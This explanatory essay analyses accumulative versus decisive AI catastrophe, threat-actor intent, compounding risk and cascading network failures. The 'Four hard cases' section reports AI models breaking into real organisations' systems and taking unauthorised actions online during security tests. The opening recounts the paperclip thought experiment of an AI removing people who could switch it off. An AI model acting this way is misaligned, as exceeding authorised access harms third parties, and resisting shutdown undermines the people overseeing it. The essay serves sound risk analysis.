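# Gradual, accumulative AI risk with and without intentional threat actors

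## Sudden and gradual paths to an AI catastrophe

Accumulative AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe through many smaller harms that build up and interact over time. Most writing about AI catastrophe has instead focused on decisive risk, the risk that one abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a machine far more intelligent than any human, causes a catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) drew this contrast in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Both paths end in what the literature calls an existential catastrophe.

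### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, and an existential risk is the risk of such a catastrophe. The wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which describes outcomes that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, would not meet this definition. Both would be extremely horrible, but Bostrom counts them as endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

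Some outcomes count as existential catastrophes even though people survive them. The philosopher Toby Ord describes a world in ruins, where civilisation has collapsed and nobody can ever rebuild it, and a world in chains, where a totalitarian regime rules the whole planet indefinitely. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support without hastening extinction. A definition that covered only extinction would miss all of these outcomes, which may be nearly as bad.

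But it is hard to know whether a catastrophe is permanent. Bostrom thinks a collapsed civilisation might never recover because we may already have used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, though he grants that surviving technical knowledge would make recovery easier. Greaves notes that someone living just after a dictatorship had seized the world could not be certain it would last. She adds that if an existential catastrophe is defined by the value actually lost, nobody can be sure beforehand which events would qualify, though it still makes sense to speak of reducing the risk of one. Permanence is even harder to establish in a slow catastrophe, because there may be no day of takeover and people halfway through the decline would struggle to distinguish it from a temporary one.

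### One decisive event

The usual illustration of a decisive catastrophe is the paperclip maximiser, a 2003 thought experiment that Kasirzadeh takes as her model case. Someone builds a superintelligence, a machine more intelligent than humans, and gives it one goal: make as many paperclips as possible. The machine realises that it can't make any while it is switched off, so it has a reason to get rid of the people who might switch it off. It also realises that it could make paperclips from the matter in human bodies.

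The story depends on two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that a high level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, even a trivial one. The second, instrumental convergence, is that almost any final goal makes it useful to stay in existence and gather resources. Together they explain how a harmless instruction becomes lethal in the story. Each computer the machine acquires makes it more capable, which helps it acquire the next, and people become less able to intervene as its reach grows.

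The speed of a catastrophe does not indicate whether anyone intended it. In the paperclip story, the builder wanted paperclips, and neither the builder nor the machine is malicious. But a sudden catastrophe could also involve malice, as in the disaster on Bostrom's 2002 list in which a person deliberately releases microscopic self-replicating robots that eat up the biosphere.

The word "decisive" comes from Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes as understanding a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than several events whose combined effect is bad. Read strictly, this would rule out accumulative risk by definition, but Ord does not hold to the strict reading. In his remarks on climate change, collected in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, his main concern is that people alive now could make a much later disaster almost inevitable. The existential catastrophe would then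 occur at the point of no return, perhaps long before the worst of the suffering, and it might not look like a catastrophe to anyone present. Ord's view requires that humanity's potential be lost at some point but leaves open how the world gets there, which is where Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses differ.

### Many smaller disruptions

Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis is that the existential danger from superintelligence lies in sudden, very large events that either wipe humanity out or damage its prospects beyond repair. Her accumulative hypothesis is that AI existential risks arise when successive "smaller, lower-severity disruptions" build up. Together they gradually weaken "systemic resilience", a system's capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it, until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

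She finds three differences between the two paths. The first is the source of the disturbance, which is a single superintelligence on the decisive path and many AI systems of different kinds on the accumulative path. Each of these systems does limited damage in its own area, and none poses an existential threat alone. For example, one helps criminals break into household devices, another floods the news with fabrications, and a third makes workers redundant.

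Harm also spreads differently on the two paths. A superintelligence would be connected to nearly everything, including financial markets, supply chains and communications, so its actions in one place would quickly affect the rest. Ordinary AI systems affect particular clusters of institutions, and the harm spreads through the connections those clusters already have. Job losses, for instance, might do most of their further damage through politics and leave some other parts of society largely unaffected for years.

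The decisive path to catastrophe accelerates in one direction, while the accumulative path is uneven. Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative path as a zigzag line, on which societies partly recover from one disruption before the next arrives but grow more fragile overall. As the damage accumulates, they become less able to correct themselves, and each new disruption becomes more likely to worsen existing problems than to prompt repairs.

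The accumulative path ends with a trigger and a collapse, as the decisive path does, but its trigger can be smaller. Kasirzadeh supposes that once systems are fragile enough, a modest disturbance that a healthy society would have survived can bring them down. If the final event would have destroyed a healthy society too, the years of erosion explain little and the catastrophe was decisive. Defending the accumulative hypothesis therefore requires showing that the smaller harms weaken society's ability to recover, and a long list of harms is not enough to show that.

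Her hypotheses describe causal paths, and she assigns no probabilities to them. She acknowledges that several researchers had already moved away from the decisive picture. The general idea of a gradual path is much older than the AI systems she has in mind.

### Earlier slow endings and the climate analogy

In 2002 Bostrom sorted existential risks into four groups. A bang is a relatively sudden extinction, caused by an accident or a deliberate act. In a crunch, human life goes on but humanity never develops beyond roughly its present condition. In a shriek, a more advanced "posthuman" form of life arises but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but evolves, "gradually but irrevocably", until the things we value have disappeared or survive only in traces.

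Bostrom thought two kinds of whimper had significant probability, and only one of these slow endings requires an enemy. In the first, evolutionary competition wears away our potential or even our core values. He mentions a related possibility, a race to colonise space in which selection favours whoever spends everything on sending out more probes. The universe's resources would then go on expansion and little else, even if no participant wanted that result. In the second, a hostile extraterrestrial civilisation with better technology conquers ours, which by then covers so much space that the conquest takes a very long time.

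Bostrom thought people making long-term plans should worry about the whimper that involves no enemy. It might take a long time to play out, but near-term choices could decide whether it started, and once started it might be difficult or impossible to stop. His whimpers differ somewhat from the catastrophes Kasirzadeh describes, since they befall a civilisation far more advanced than ours and need no final trigger. But in both cases, a slow process can become irreversible long before it has done most of its harm.

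Kasirzadeh uses the standard analogy of climate change. Individual greenhouse gas emissions seem minor, but together they change the climate in ways that may be irreversible. She also makes a comparison with the spread of nuclear weapons, where each addition to the stockpile slightly raises international tension and with it the danger of a catastrophic war.

The comparisons with climate change and the nuclear build-up differ in the role of hostile intent. Global warming is a by-product of heating homes and running factories, and the climate can pass a point of no return without any act comparable to starting a war. States acquire nuclear weapons to be able to threaten someone, and somebody would have to start the war that the build-up leads towards. If AI harms accumulate as emissions do, ordinary conduct could lead to a catastrophe, whereas if they accumulate as weapons do, hostility is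 part of the process from the start.

Neither comparison fits exactly. Greenhouse gases mix in one atmosphere, and scientists can measure their concentration. Fraud, unemployment and distrust have no common unit, so it is much less clear what it would mean for them to add up. The climate case also shows how much the label depends on the scenario. Bostrom lists moderate global warming as an endurable risk and puts runaway warming, which may have happened on Venus, among the bangs.

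The comparison with climate change can also mislead about speed, because "gradual" in this debate need not mean over generations. Kasirzadeh attaches no units to the time axis of her diagram. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, assumes that people can still follow and respond to change, at least with the help of AI tools, and contrasts this with upheaval over weeks, days or even hours. Almost any change is gradual by that standard. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that economies, cultures and states have changed radically within years, as when governments seized property or revoked people's rights. A catastrophe that took a decade would be slow compared with the paperclip maximiser scenario, but still too fast for many legislatures and courts to respond to.

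### Misuse, accident and structure

AI catastrophes can be sorted by speed or by intent. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats these separately, listing sudden and gradual loss of control over AI as two risks and intent as one of seven dimensions along which any risk can vary. Chin also avoids the common phrase "threat modelling" because it implies a threat actor (a person, group or state that deliberately acts against others' security or interests), and some AI risks have no clear threat actor.

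*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) provides the most useful vocabulary for such cases. At the time, most discussions divided AI harm into misuse and accident. Misuse means that someone uses AI unethically, most clearly when the motive is malicious, as when a fraudster automates emails that trick people into giving up their passwords. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural harm, which arises because a technology changes the situation in which people compete and make choices. If AI makes it cheaper to use machines than to hire people, workers lose their jobs even though every system works properly and no employer wishes them ill.

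Their historical example is the railways of Europe before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis of largely defensive decisions into a vast war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but the trains ran as designed, and this effect did not require anyone to misuse them.

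To distinguish structural harm from other kinds, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask what would happen if one person had behaved differently. Stopping a fraudster or making an engineer more careful may greatly reduce the chance of harm. In a structural case, the chance would stay about the same, because someone else in the same position would face the same pressures. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than which event set it off. The comparison suits accumulative risk well, because an attacker may trigger a catastrophe without having helped create the conditions that made it possible.

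In practice the categories overlap, as when commercial pressure makes an accident more likely. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. They felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

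The same harm can also be classified in different ways. Bales, who borrows the division, discusses surveillance under misuse by malicious people. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list the erosion of privacy as a structural harm, since it can happen just because AI makes personal data easier to collect and sell, though they allow that malice can also cause it. Both classifications are reasonable, because whether anyone intended a harm depends on how it came about in the particular case.

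A gradual catastrophe would involve many harms, some deliberate and some not. In Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario, hostile uses of AI do much of the damage that weakens society, and a coordinated cyberattack on power grids then triggers the collapse. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual disempowerment in which competition leads firms, states and individuals to replace people with AI until humans lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture. This could happen without anyone intending it.

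## What counts as an intentional threat actor

Whether a slow catastrophe requires people who mean harm depends on what counts as meaning harm, since "intentional" can describe several states of mind. Imagine four people who each leave a neighbour without heating in winter. A vandal smashes the boiler out of hatred. A thief takes the boiler to sell it. A workshop owner knows that drawing so much gas from a shared pipe will leave the neighbour's radiators cold, and regrets this, but does it anyway. A gardener digging a pond cuts a pipe that wasn't on any map.

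The vandal aims at harm, the thief aims at gain through a harmful act, the workshop owner foresees harm as a side effect, and the gardener does not foresee it. The thief and the workshop owner are the hardest to tell apart, because both want money and neither has a grudge. But the thief's plan can't work unless the neighbour loses the boiler, while the workshop would run just as well if the neighbour had electric heaters. So one way to tell a means from a side effect is to ask whether the plan would still succeed if the harm didn't occur.

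Only the vandal and the thief act against the neighbour deliberately, so only they are threat actors. The distinction concerns causes more than blame, since knowingly freezing a neighbour may be as bad as robbing one. Threat actors adapt to defences in a way that people who cause side effects usually do not. If the neighbour fits a better lock, the thief has a reason to bring better tools. The workshop owner has no reason to defeat the neighbour's electric heaters, and would probably welcome them.

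### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers how many people must want destruction before it happens. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make, but nobody knew that before doing the physics.

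The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. This is a lower bar than existential catastrophe, because humanity might recover, though he notes that a version of the hypothesis could cover existential catastrophes too.

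The semi-anarchic default condition is more or less the world as it is. States can't monitor people closely enough to make crime virtually impossible, even crime that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. They also have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely. Many people mainly pursue money, power, status or convenience, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

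In a type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Ease and destructiveness can substitute for each other. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a germ that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. The number of people with access matters as much as their motives. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, a thousand people able to make it would probably include nobody willing to use it, but a billion would include about a thousand.

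Even people willing to destroy a city differ in their state of mind. Bostrom's list of possible motives includes hatred, revenge, delusion, curiosity and extortion, and an extortionist may care only about the ransom.

Unlike type 1, a type-2b vulnerability does not require anyone willing to destroy. It exists when a great many actors have incentives to do something slightly damaging and the combined effect is devastating. Bostrom imagines a world where greenhouse gases warm the climate several times more strongly than in ours, so that temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. He adds that the gases might build up for a long time with little visible effect before temperatures suddenly rose. No individual driver or factory could devastate such a world. The damage occurs because driving and manufacturing appeal to ordinary people, and it would be negligible if only a tiny fraction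 of them did either.

Type 2a falls between the two. Here powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect, so whichever side strikes first survives and the other is destroyed. A government that did not want war for its own sake might then launch its missiles out of fear. It would still be killing deliberately, because a first strike protects the attacker only by destroying the enemy's weapons. An actor responding to incentives can therefore inflict enormous harm on purpose, even from a motive as ordinary as security.

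Bostrom also places some unwanted disasters in type 2a. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom supposes that the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of ending all life, and that settling the matter would have taken another ten years. The leaders of the American bomb project might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Rivalry would have given them a reason to risk a disaster that nobody wanted. Bostrom puts cases of bad luck in a separate type 0, in which even perfectly coordinated actors would go ahead because they had misjudged the danger.

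### Objections to the urn and the residual

The main criticism is that the urn makes invention look like a lottery. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that technologies grow out of earlier ones by traceable steps, so researchers could map the possibilities and identify dangerous branches in advance instead of waiting for a black ball to appear. He concedes that such a map would be very complex, but argues that many technical projects once thought impossible later became routine.

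The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, agrees that dangerous weapons seldom come about by chance, but this makes him more worried, because people who understand a subject can search directly for its most destructive possibilities. He also describes a planet covered in magnesium sand with a carbon dioxide atmosphere, where fire is almost unknown. Its inhabitants would have to learn a good deal of chemistry before they had any reason to suspect that a little oxygen and an intense spark could set the whole surface alight, and by then starting the fire would be trivial. A list of dangerous technologies might omit the most important ones for the same reason.

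Neither argument settles whether the hypothesis is true. Bostrom regards that as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. Nielsen proposes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which we are extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, and suggests treating the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum. His most useful observation for accumulative risk is that a technology's danger depends partly on the state of the world it arrives in. For example, whether a germ can start a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity. Similarly, a society that had lost much of its resilience might be vulnerable to a technology it could once have coped with.

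Ćirković's other objection is that the size of the apocalyptic residual depends on how societies treat their members. Ćirković's example is Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the residual, and that more surveillance, one of Bostrom's proposed remedies, could radicalise more people. A novel is poor evidence for the size of this effect, but it is hard to deny that institutions influence how many people come to want revenge. If so, harms that nobody intended can produce people who intend further harm.

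### How risk catalogues record intent

The largest attempt to count intentional and unintentional AI risks is a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and had enough information to classify 1,480 of them by cause. Of these, they coded 35 per cent as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional. The remaining 30 per cent did not clearly specify intent or could occur either way.

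The even split does not show what share of risks requires a threat actor. Slattery and colleagues define an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal and an unintentional one as an unexpected outcome. Taken literally, these definitions class the workshop owner as intentional, along with the vandal and the thief, and only the gardener as unintentional. The intentional share also includes risks that the source frameworks attribute to AI systems. In a supplementary table by Slattery and colleagues, the rows for risks that are both intentional and caused by humans add up to about 23 per cent of the total. Some of those presumably involve foreseen side effects, so the share that requires a threat actor may be smaller.

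These percentages also only count entries in lists. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact, and interactions are central to any account of accumulation. They left out some descriptions as too broad to classify, such as "damage to political and economic institutions". This rule may be sensible for a database, but it excludes the kind of harm that would make up a gradual catastrophe.

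Intent is more common in reports of actual incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, also uses a language model to classify cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms. The model labelled about half of them as intentionally caused, and the Initiative reports that this proportion rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Malicious use was the largest category, and the vast majority of its cases involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. But people submit these reports voluntarily, and a faked video of a politician is much more likely to be reported than a slow fall in hiring, so the figures are better evidence that deliberate misuse is common than that it outweighs other harm.

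Chin classifies whole catastrophes instead of single harms. Cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons count as intentional, gradual loss of control counts as unintentional, and sudden loss of control could be either. The label for gradual loss of control is questionable because Chin describes it in the terms of Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, and Kasirzadeh's scenario includes many attackers. Chin then works through a different pathway, in which AI displaces workers until they can no longer afford to meet their basic needs. "Unintentional" suits that pathway well, but one label can't describe both it and Kasirzadeh's scenario.

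The label also affects which remedies people consider. Chin lists measures such as checking customers' identities and disrupting malicious use for intentional risks, and accountability rules and analyzing the causes of past failures for unintentional ones. Someone who relied only on the second list would be poorly prepared for a gradual catastrophe caused partly by attackers.

### The removal test

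One way to check how much a scenario depends on threat actors is to remove everyone who means harm and see whether it still reaches the same outcome. This removal test is this reference's own, not an established method. It removes people who aim at harm, people who use harm as a means to something else, and anyone whom later events would turn into an attacker, such as Ćirković's embittered scientist. People who foresee harm without intending it stay in the scenario, as do people who don't foresee it, and all of them keep their usual incentives.

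The removal test differs from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's question about structural harm, which is whether the danger would remain if one person had behaved differently. If the police arrest one gang of online extortionists, another may well take over its business, so extortion can look structural by their standard. If all the gangs were removed at once, as in the removal test, the extortion would stop.

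Removing the attackers would prevent Bostrom's type-1 disasters, because nobody would be left to use the weapon. His type-2b disasters would still happen, because the drivers and factory owners would still be there. In other scenarios, the disaster might still happen without attackers, but later or in a milder form. The attackers would then have made it worse without being necessary for it.

The test gives less satisfying results for type 2a. A president who launches missiles out of fear uses destruction as a means, so the test removes the president and the war does not happen. But almost anyone else in that office might have done the same, so keeping wicked people out of it would be of little use. The test can show that a scenario needs deliberate harm, but not why people would choose to inflict it. It also applies only to scenarios, since nobody can rerun a real society without its criminals.

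### Four hard cases

A ransomware gang breaks into an organisation's computers, locks the files and demands payment for the key. Its members may want only money, but victims pay because they have lost their files or fear losing them. The gang therefore uses harm as a means of getting money, which makes it a threat actor. Slattery and colleagues likewise put fraud and blackmail for personal advantage under malicious actors. Other consequences of the same attack can be side effects. If the gang locks a hospital's files and a patient dies because of the delay, the gang may have foreseen that death as possible without needing it to get paid.

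A firm that knows its product harms users is usually in the same position as the workshop owner. It wants sales and would gladly sell the same product without the injuries. The harm could count as intentional under the repository's definition because the firm expects it, but the removal test, which takes out threat actors, leaves the firm in. The firm is much closer to the thief if its income depends on the harm itself. For example, if an app earns money only from users who can't stop using it, and the firm designs it to make them compulsive, then the compulsion is part of the firm's plan.

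A firm's state of mind can also change while its conduct stays the same. Chin recalls that manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators and air conditioners for years before scientists proposed in 1974 that these chemicals might destroy the ozone layer. Governments did not sign the treaty to phase them out until 1987. A manufacturer that kept using them between 1974 and 1987 could no longer say that nobody had suspected the harm.

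A government that extends surveillance is harder to classify, because the same cameras can serve several purposes. If it wants to find and jail its critics, it is a threat actor towards them. If it wants to catch terrorists and knows that innocent people will also become afraid to speak, their fear is a side effect. Chin groups AI surveillance that entrenches authoritarian rule with the intentional risks, which fits jailing critics better than catching terrorists. Ministers may disagree or lie about the purpose, and a later government may use a system built against terrorists on its opponents. The same uncertainty applies to leaders who seek power step by step. In such cases it makes sense to run the removal test twice, once with the government counted as a threat actor and once without. If the scenario reaches its end both times, the government's motive matters less than the system it built.

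The last case involves no human attacker. On 30 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the real computer systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company deliberately ran the models without their usual cyber safeguards, and a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment gave them internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this access to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test runs after OpenAI reported that several of its models had accessed the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in records that its first search had missed.

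The people who ran the Anthropic tests wanted the models to attack something, but they thought the targets were simulated. They resemble the gardener, though what they were handling was much more dangerous. In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. The testers did not intend those actions, but they had more reason than the Anthropic testers to foresee the danger because they knew the model was connected to the internet.

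The models themselves may have acted intentionally under the definition used by Slattery and colleagues, which allows an AI system to be the cause of an intentional risk. Breaking in was a step towards completing the assigned task, and the definition does not require the system to have a mind or to want anyone to suffer. A threat actor, however, is a person, group or state, so these intrusions had none. The removal test gives the same result, because there is nobody to remove and the intrusions still happen.

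An accumulative catastrophe could therefore include cyberattacks, or even end with one, without a human attacker. For that to happen, AI systems doing ordinary work would have to cause as much damage as a determined enemy. The incidents of 2026 are limited evidence for this, because they were few and took place in tests where the models had instructions to attack and lacked their usual safeguards.

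## How small harms add up to a large one

A hundred cyberattacks might do more harm than one for several reasons. More attacks mean more chances that one of them is ruinous. Damage may pile up faster than people can repair it. Each attack may leave its victims less able to withstand the next. An attack may also coincide with another problem, so that each makes the other worse. People call all of these accumulation, but they work differently, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

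### Four kinds of accumulation

The simplest kind is repeated chances of the same disaster. If an event has a chance p of causing disaster each time it happens, and the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in n occasions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

where (1 − p)^n is the chance of escaping every time. A town with a 1 per cent chance of a ruinous flood each year has about a 63 per cent chance of one within a century. But nothing builds up in the meantime. The town is as safe in its ninetieth year as in its first.

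Damage builds up when people add to it faster than they or nature remove it. Some industrial chemicals break down so slowly that scientists can't yet determine their half-life, according to *Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025), a report from the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre. Even if factories stopped releasing these chemicals tomorrow, those already released would remain in soil, water and human blood.

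Resilience can decline without visible damage. A household that spends its savings can live as comfortably as before until somebody loses a job. The lost income is no larger than it would have been a year earlier, but the household can no longer absorb it. Lawrence and colleagues think something similar happened to health systems after COVID-19. The systems returned to roughly their former state, but with exhausted staff and more misinformation about vaccines, which makes another pandemic crisis more likely.

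Harms can also multiply one another. If H stands for harm, this means that

H(A and B) > H(A) + H(B)

A power cut and forged emergency announcements may do more harm together than the sum of what each would do alone, because people without power have fewer ways to check whether an announcement is real. Harms can also partly offset each other, as when a recession reduces travel and so slows the spread of a disease. A long list of simultaneous harms therefore doesn't show that they make each other worse. To test whether they do, researchers have to choose a particular outcome to measure, such as deaths or lost output.

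Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis depends mainly on declining resilience and on harms that compound one another, although her comparison with greenhouse gases illustrates a quantity that builds up over time. A rise in the number of cyberattacks would only mean more chances of disaster, so it would not support the hypothesis by itself.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a society suffers one serious attack a month for ten years, or 120 attacks. If each attack has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing collapse, the total chance of collapse over the ten years is about 11 per cent. If resilience falls, so that the chance rises evenly from 0.1 per cent for the first attack to 5 per cent for the last, the total is about 96 per cent. Both totals come from the formula 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₂₀), where each p is the chance that the corresponding attack causes collapse.

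| Attacks in ten years | Chance of collapse per attack | Total chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.1% throughout | 11% |
| 60 | 0.1% throughout | 6% |
| 120 | climbs from 0.1% to 5% | 96% |
| 60 | climbs from 0.1% to 5% | 79% |
| 60 | climbs from 0.1% to about 2.6% | 55% |

Most of the danger comes late. With 120 attacks and falling resilience, the chance of collapse rises from about 4 per cent in the first year to about 44 per cent in the tenth, for a society that has survived the first nine. Someone who judged the danger by the first few years would badly underestimate it.

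If resilience holds, halving the number of attacks nearly halves the total risk, from 11 to 6 per cent. If resilience is falling, halving the attacks only reduces the risk from 96 to 79 per cent, because the society still faces many attacks that it is poorly placed to survive. To get back to about 11 per cent by preventing attacks alone, it would have to cut them from 120 to about five.

The total depends roughly on the number of attacks multiplied by the average chance per attack, so halving either has much the same effect. Resilience matters more than the number of attacks in this example, though not in every case, because the average chance rises about 25-fold while the number of attacks only halves. This result depends mostly on the assumed rise to 5 per cent, which would need evidence in a real case.

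The example also assumes that resilience falls on the same schedule whatever the attackers do. That would be reasonable if something else were eroding it, such as cost-cutting or job losses. But if the attacks themselves erode resilience, halving them might also halve the climb, and the total would then fall to about 55 per cent. How much the police could achieve by arresting attackers therefore depends heavily on whether threat actors or ordinary incentives are weakening the society.

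The example makes several other unrealistic assumptions. It assumes that all attacks are equally severe and that nobody learns from them, though in practice a failed attack may lead defenders to fix the weakness it exposed. It also treats attacks as the only possible cause of collapse, so a society with no attackers would be safe however fragile it became. In reality, storms, bank failures or faulty software could still cause a fragile society to collapse.

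### From a disturbance to a collapse

The formulas leave out how one failure leads to another, so Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to describe the process in four steps. It starts with a disturbance, such as a bug in one AI model. The disturbance then spreads to whatever relies on that model. It becomes a cascade if each failure causes the next, for instance because other AI systems take the faulty output as input and build on the error. The last step is an abrupt transition, in which the whole system crosses a threshold and changes state, as a glass under growing pressure suddenly shatters.

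Most disturbances never get that far, because negative feedback counteracts them. When a harvest fails, higher prices lead people to waste less food and farmers to plant more. Positive feedback instead amplifies a change. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) points out that governments often respond to a jump in world food prices by restricting exports, which usually pushes prices up further. The governments may only want to feed their own people, so this kind of amplification would pass the removal test.

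Amplification can make the final harm much larger than the original event. In March 2021 one container ship, the *Ever Given*, blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. But the canal reopened and trade recovered, so amplification on this scale is far less severe than an unrecoverable collapse.

In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) use a mathematical model to show how a cascade can turn limited damage into total failure. The model has two networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the computers that control it. Each power station needs a computer, and each computer needs electricity from a station. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network. When some stations fail, their computers go down. Other computers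 then lose their connection to the main cluster, so their stations fail too, and the process continues until the failures stop or nothing is left working.

If the links within each network are random, the mathematics is fairly short. Let k be the average number of links per node, p the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, and P the share still working when the failures stop. The chance that a node has at least one link to the main cluster is 1 − e^(−kP). For a network on its own, this gives

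P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

In a pair of networks, a node and its partner must both have such a link, so the bracket appears twice:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

When P is small, the bracket is approximately kP. A small cluster in a single network can therefore hold together as long as pk is greater than 1, so the threshold is p = 1/k. In the pair, the right-hand side becomes approximately pk²P², which is much smaller than P when P is very small, so a small cluster can't hold together. The pair either keeps a large cluster or loses everything, and its threshold is higher, at p = 2.4554/k.

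With an average of four links per node, a single network keeps a main cluster as long as more than 25 per cent of its nodes survive the initial damage. Two interdependent networks need about 61 per cent, so a random loss of about 39 per cent of the nodes in one network is enough to destroy both. A single network with the same loss would still have about 54 per cent of its nodes working together. As losses grow, the single network shrinks smoothly to nothing, whereas the pair drops suddenly from about 31 per cent of its nodes working just above the threshold to none just below it.

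A review with the same title by Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010) illustrates the process with maps of Italy, which had a nationwide blackout on 28 September 2003. The maps show a run of the model, which links each computer server to the nearest power station, not a reconstruction of the actual blackout. In this run, one power station fails and switches off four servers. Three more servers lose contact with the main network, their power stations shut down, and the failures go back and forth until more than half of the system has stopped.

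Reducing the dependence between two networks can make their collapse less abrupt. If some servers have emergency power, for example, they keep working when the nearest power station fails. In simulations, the collapse was abrupt when 80 per cent of the nodes in each network depended on the other network, but gradual when 10 per cent did.

Kasirzadeh cites the model as showing how local failures can overload other components, but its nodes fail only when they lose a partner or a connection. The difference affects which safeguards would help, since spare capacity protects against overload and backup supplies protect against dependence. The model is also much simpler than a society, where a court doesn't stop working the moment a ministry does and people can make repairs during a cascade. The 61 per cent threshold therefore doesn't describe any real country, but the model does show that dependence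 between systems can turn a gradual decline into a sudden one.

Connections also protect people from small shocks, which makes the overall effect of those connections harder to judge. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow the example of a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each ladder much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Similarity has a comparable effect. In *Anticipating critical transitions*, Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) explain that a network of varied, loosely connected parts tends to change gradually, because the parts give way at different levels of stress. Similar and closely connected parts may resist change for a long time and then all give way together. If most banks and hospitals came to rely on the same AI model, they might work more reliably from day to day but be more likely to fail at the same time.

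### Stresses, triggers and crises

In the Cascade Institute's model of this process, Lawrence and colleagues define a stress as something that weakens a system's resilience over years or decades. A trigger is an event lasting seconds to weeks that pushes the weakened system out of its normal range. The resulting crisis ends when the system returns to its old equilibrium or settles into a new one. In a forest fire, for example, several seasons of drought are the stress and a lightning strike is the trigger.

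Stresses take several forms. A pressure builds up and is then suddenly released, like the strain that causes an earthquake. Depletion uses up something valuable, such as fertile land. A contradiction is a process that undermines itself, as when unregulated markets produce pollution and inequality that threaten the stability those markets need. A vulnerability is a path to failure that opens as a system grows more complex, like the dense links between banks before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

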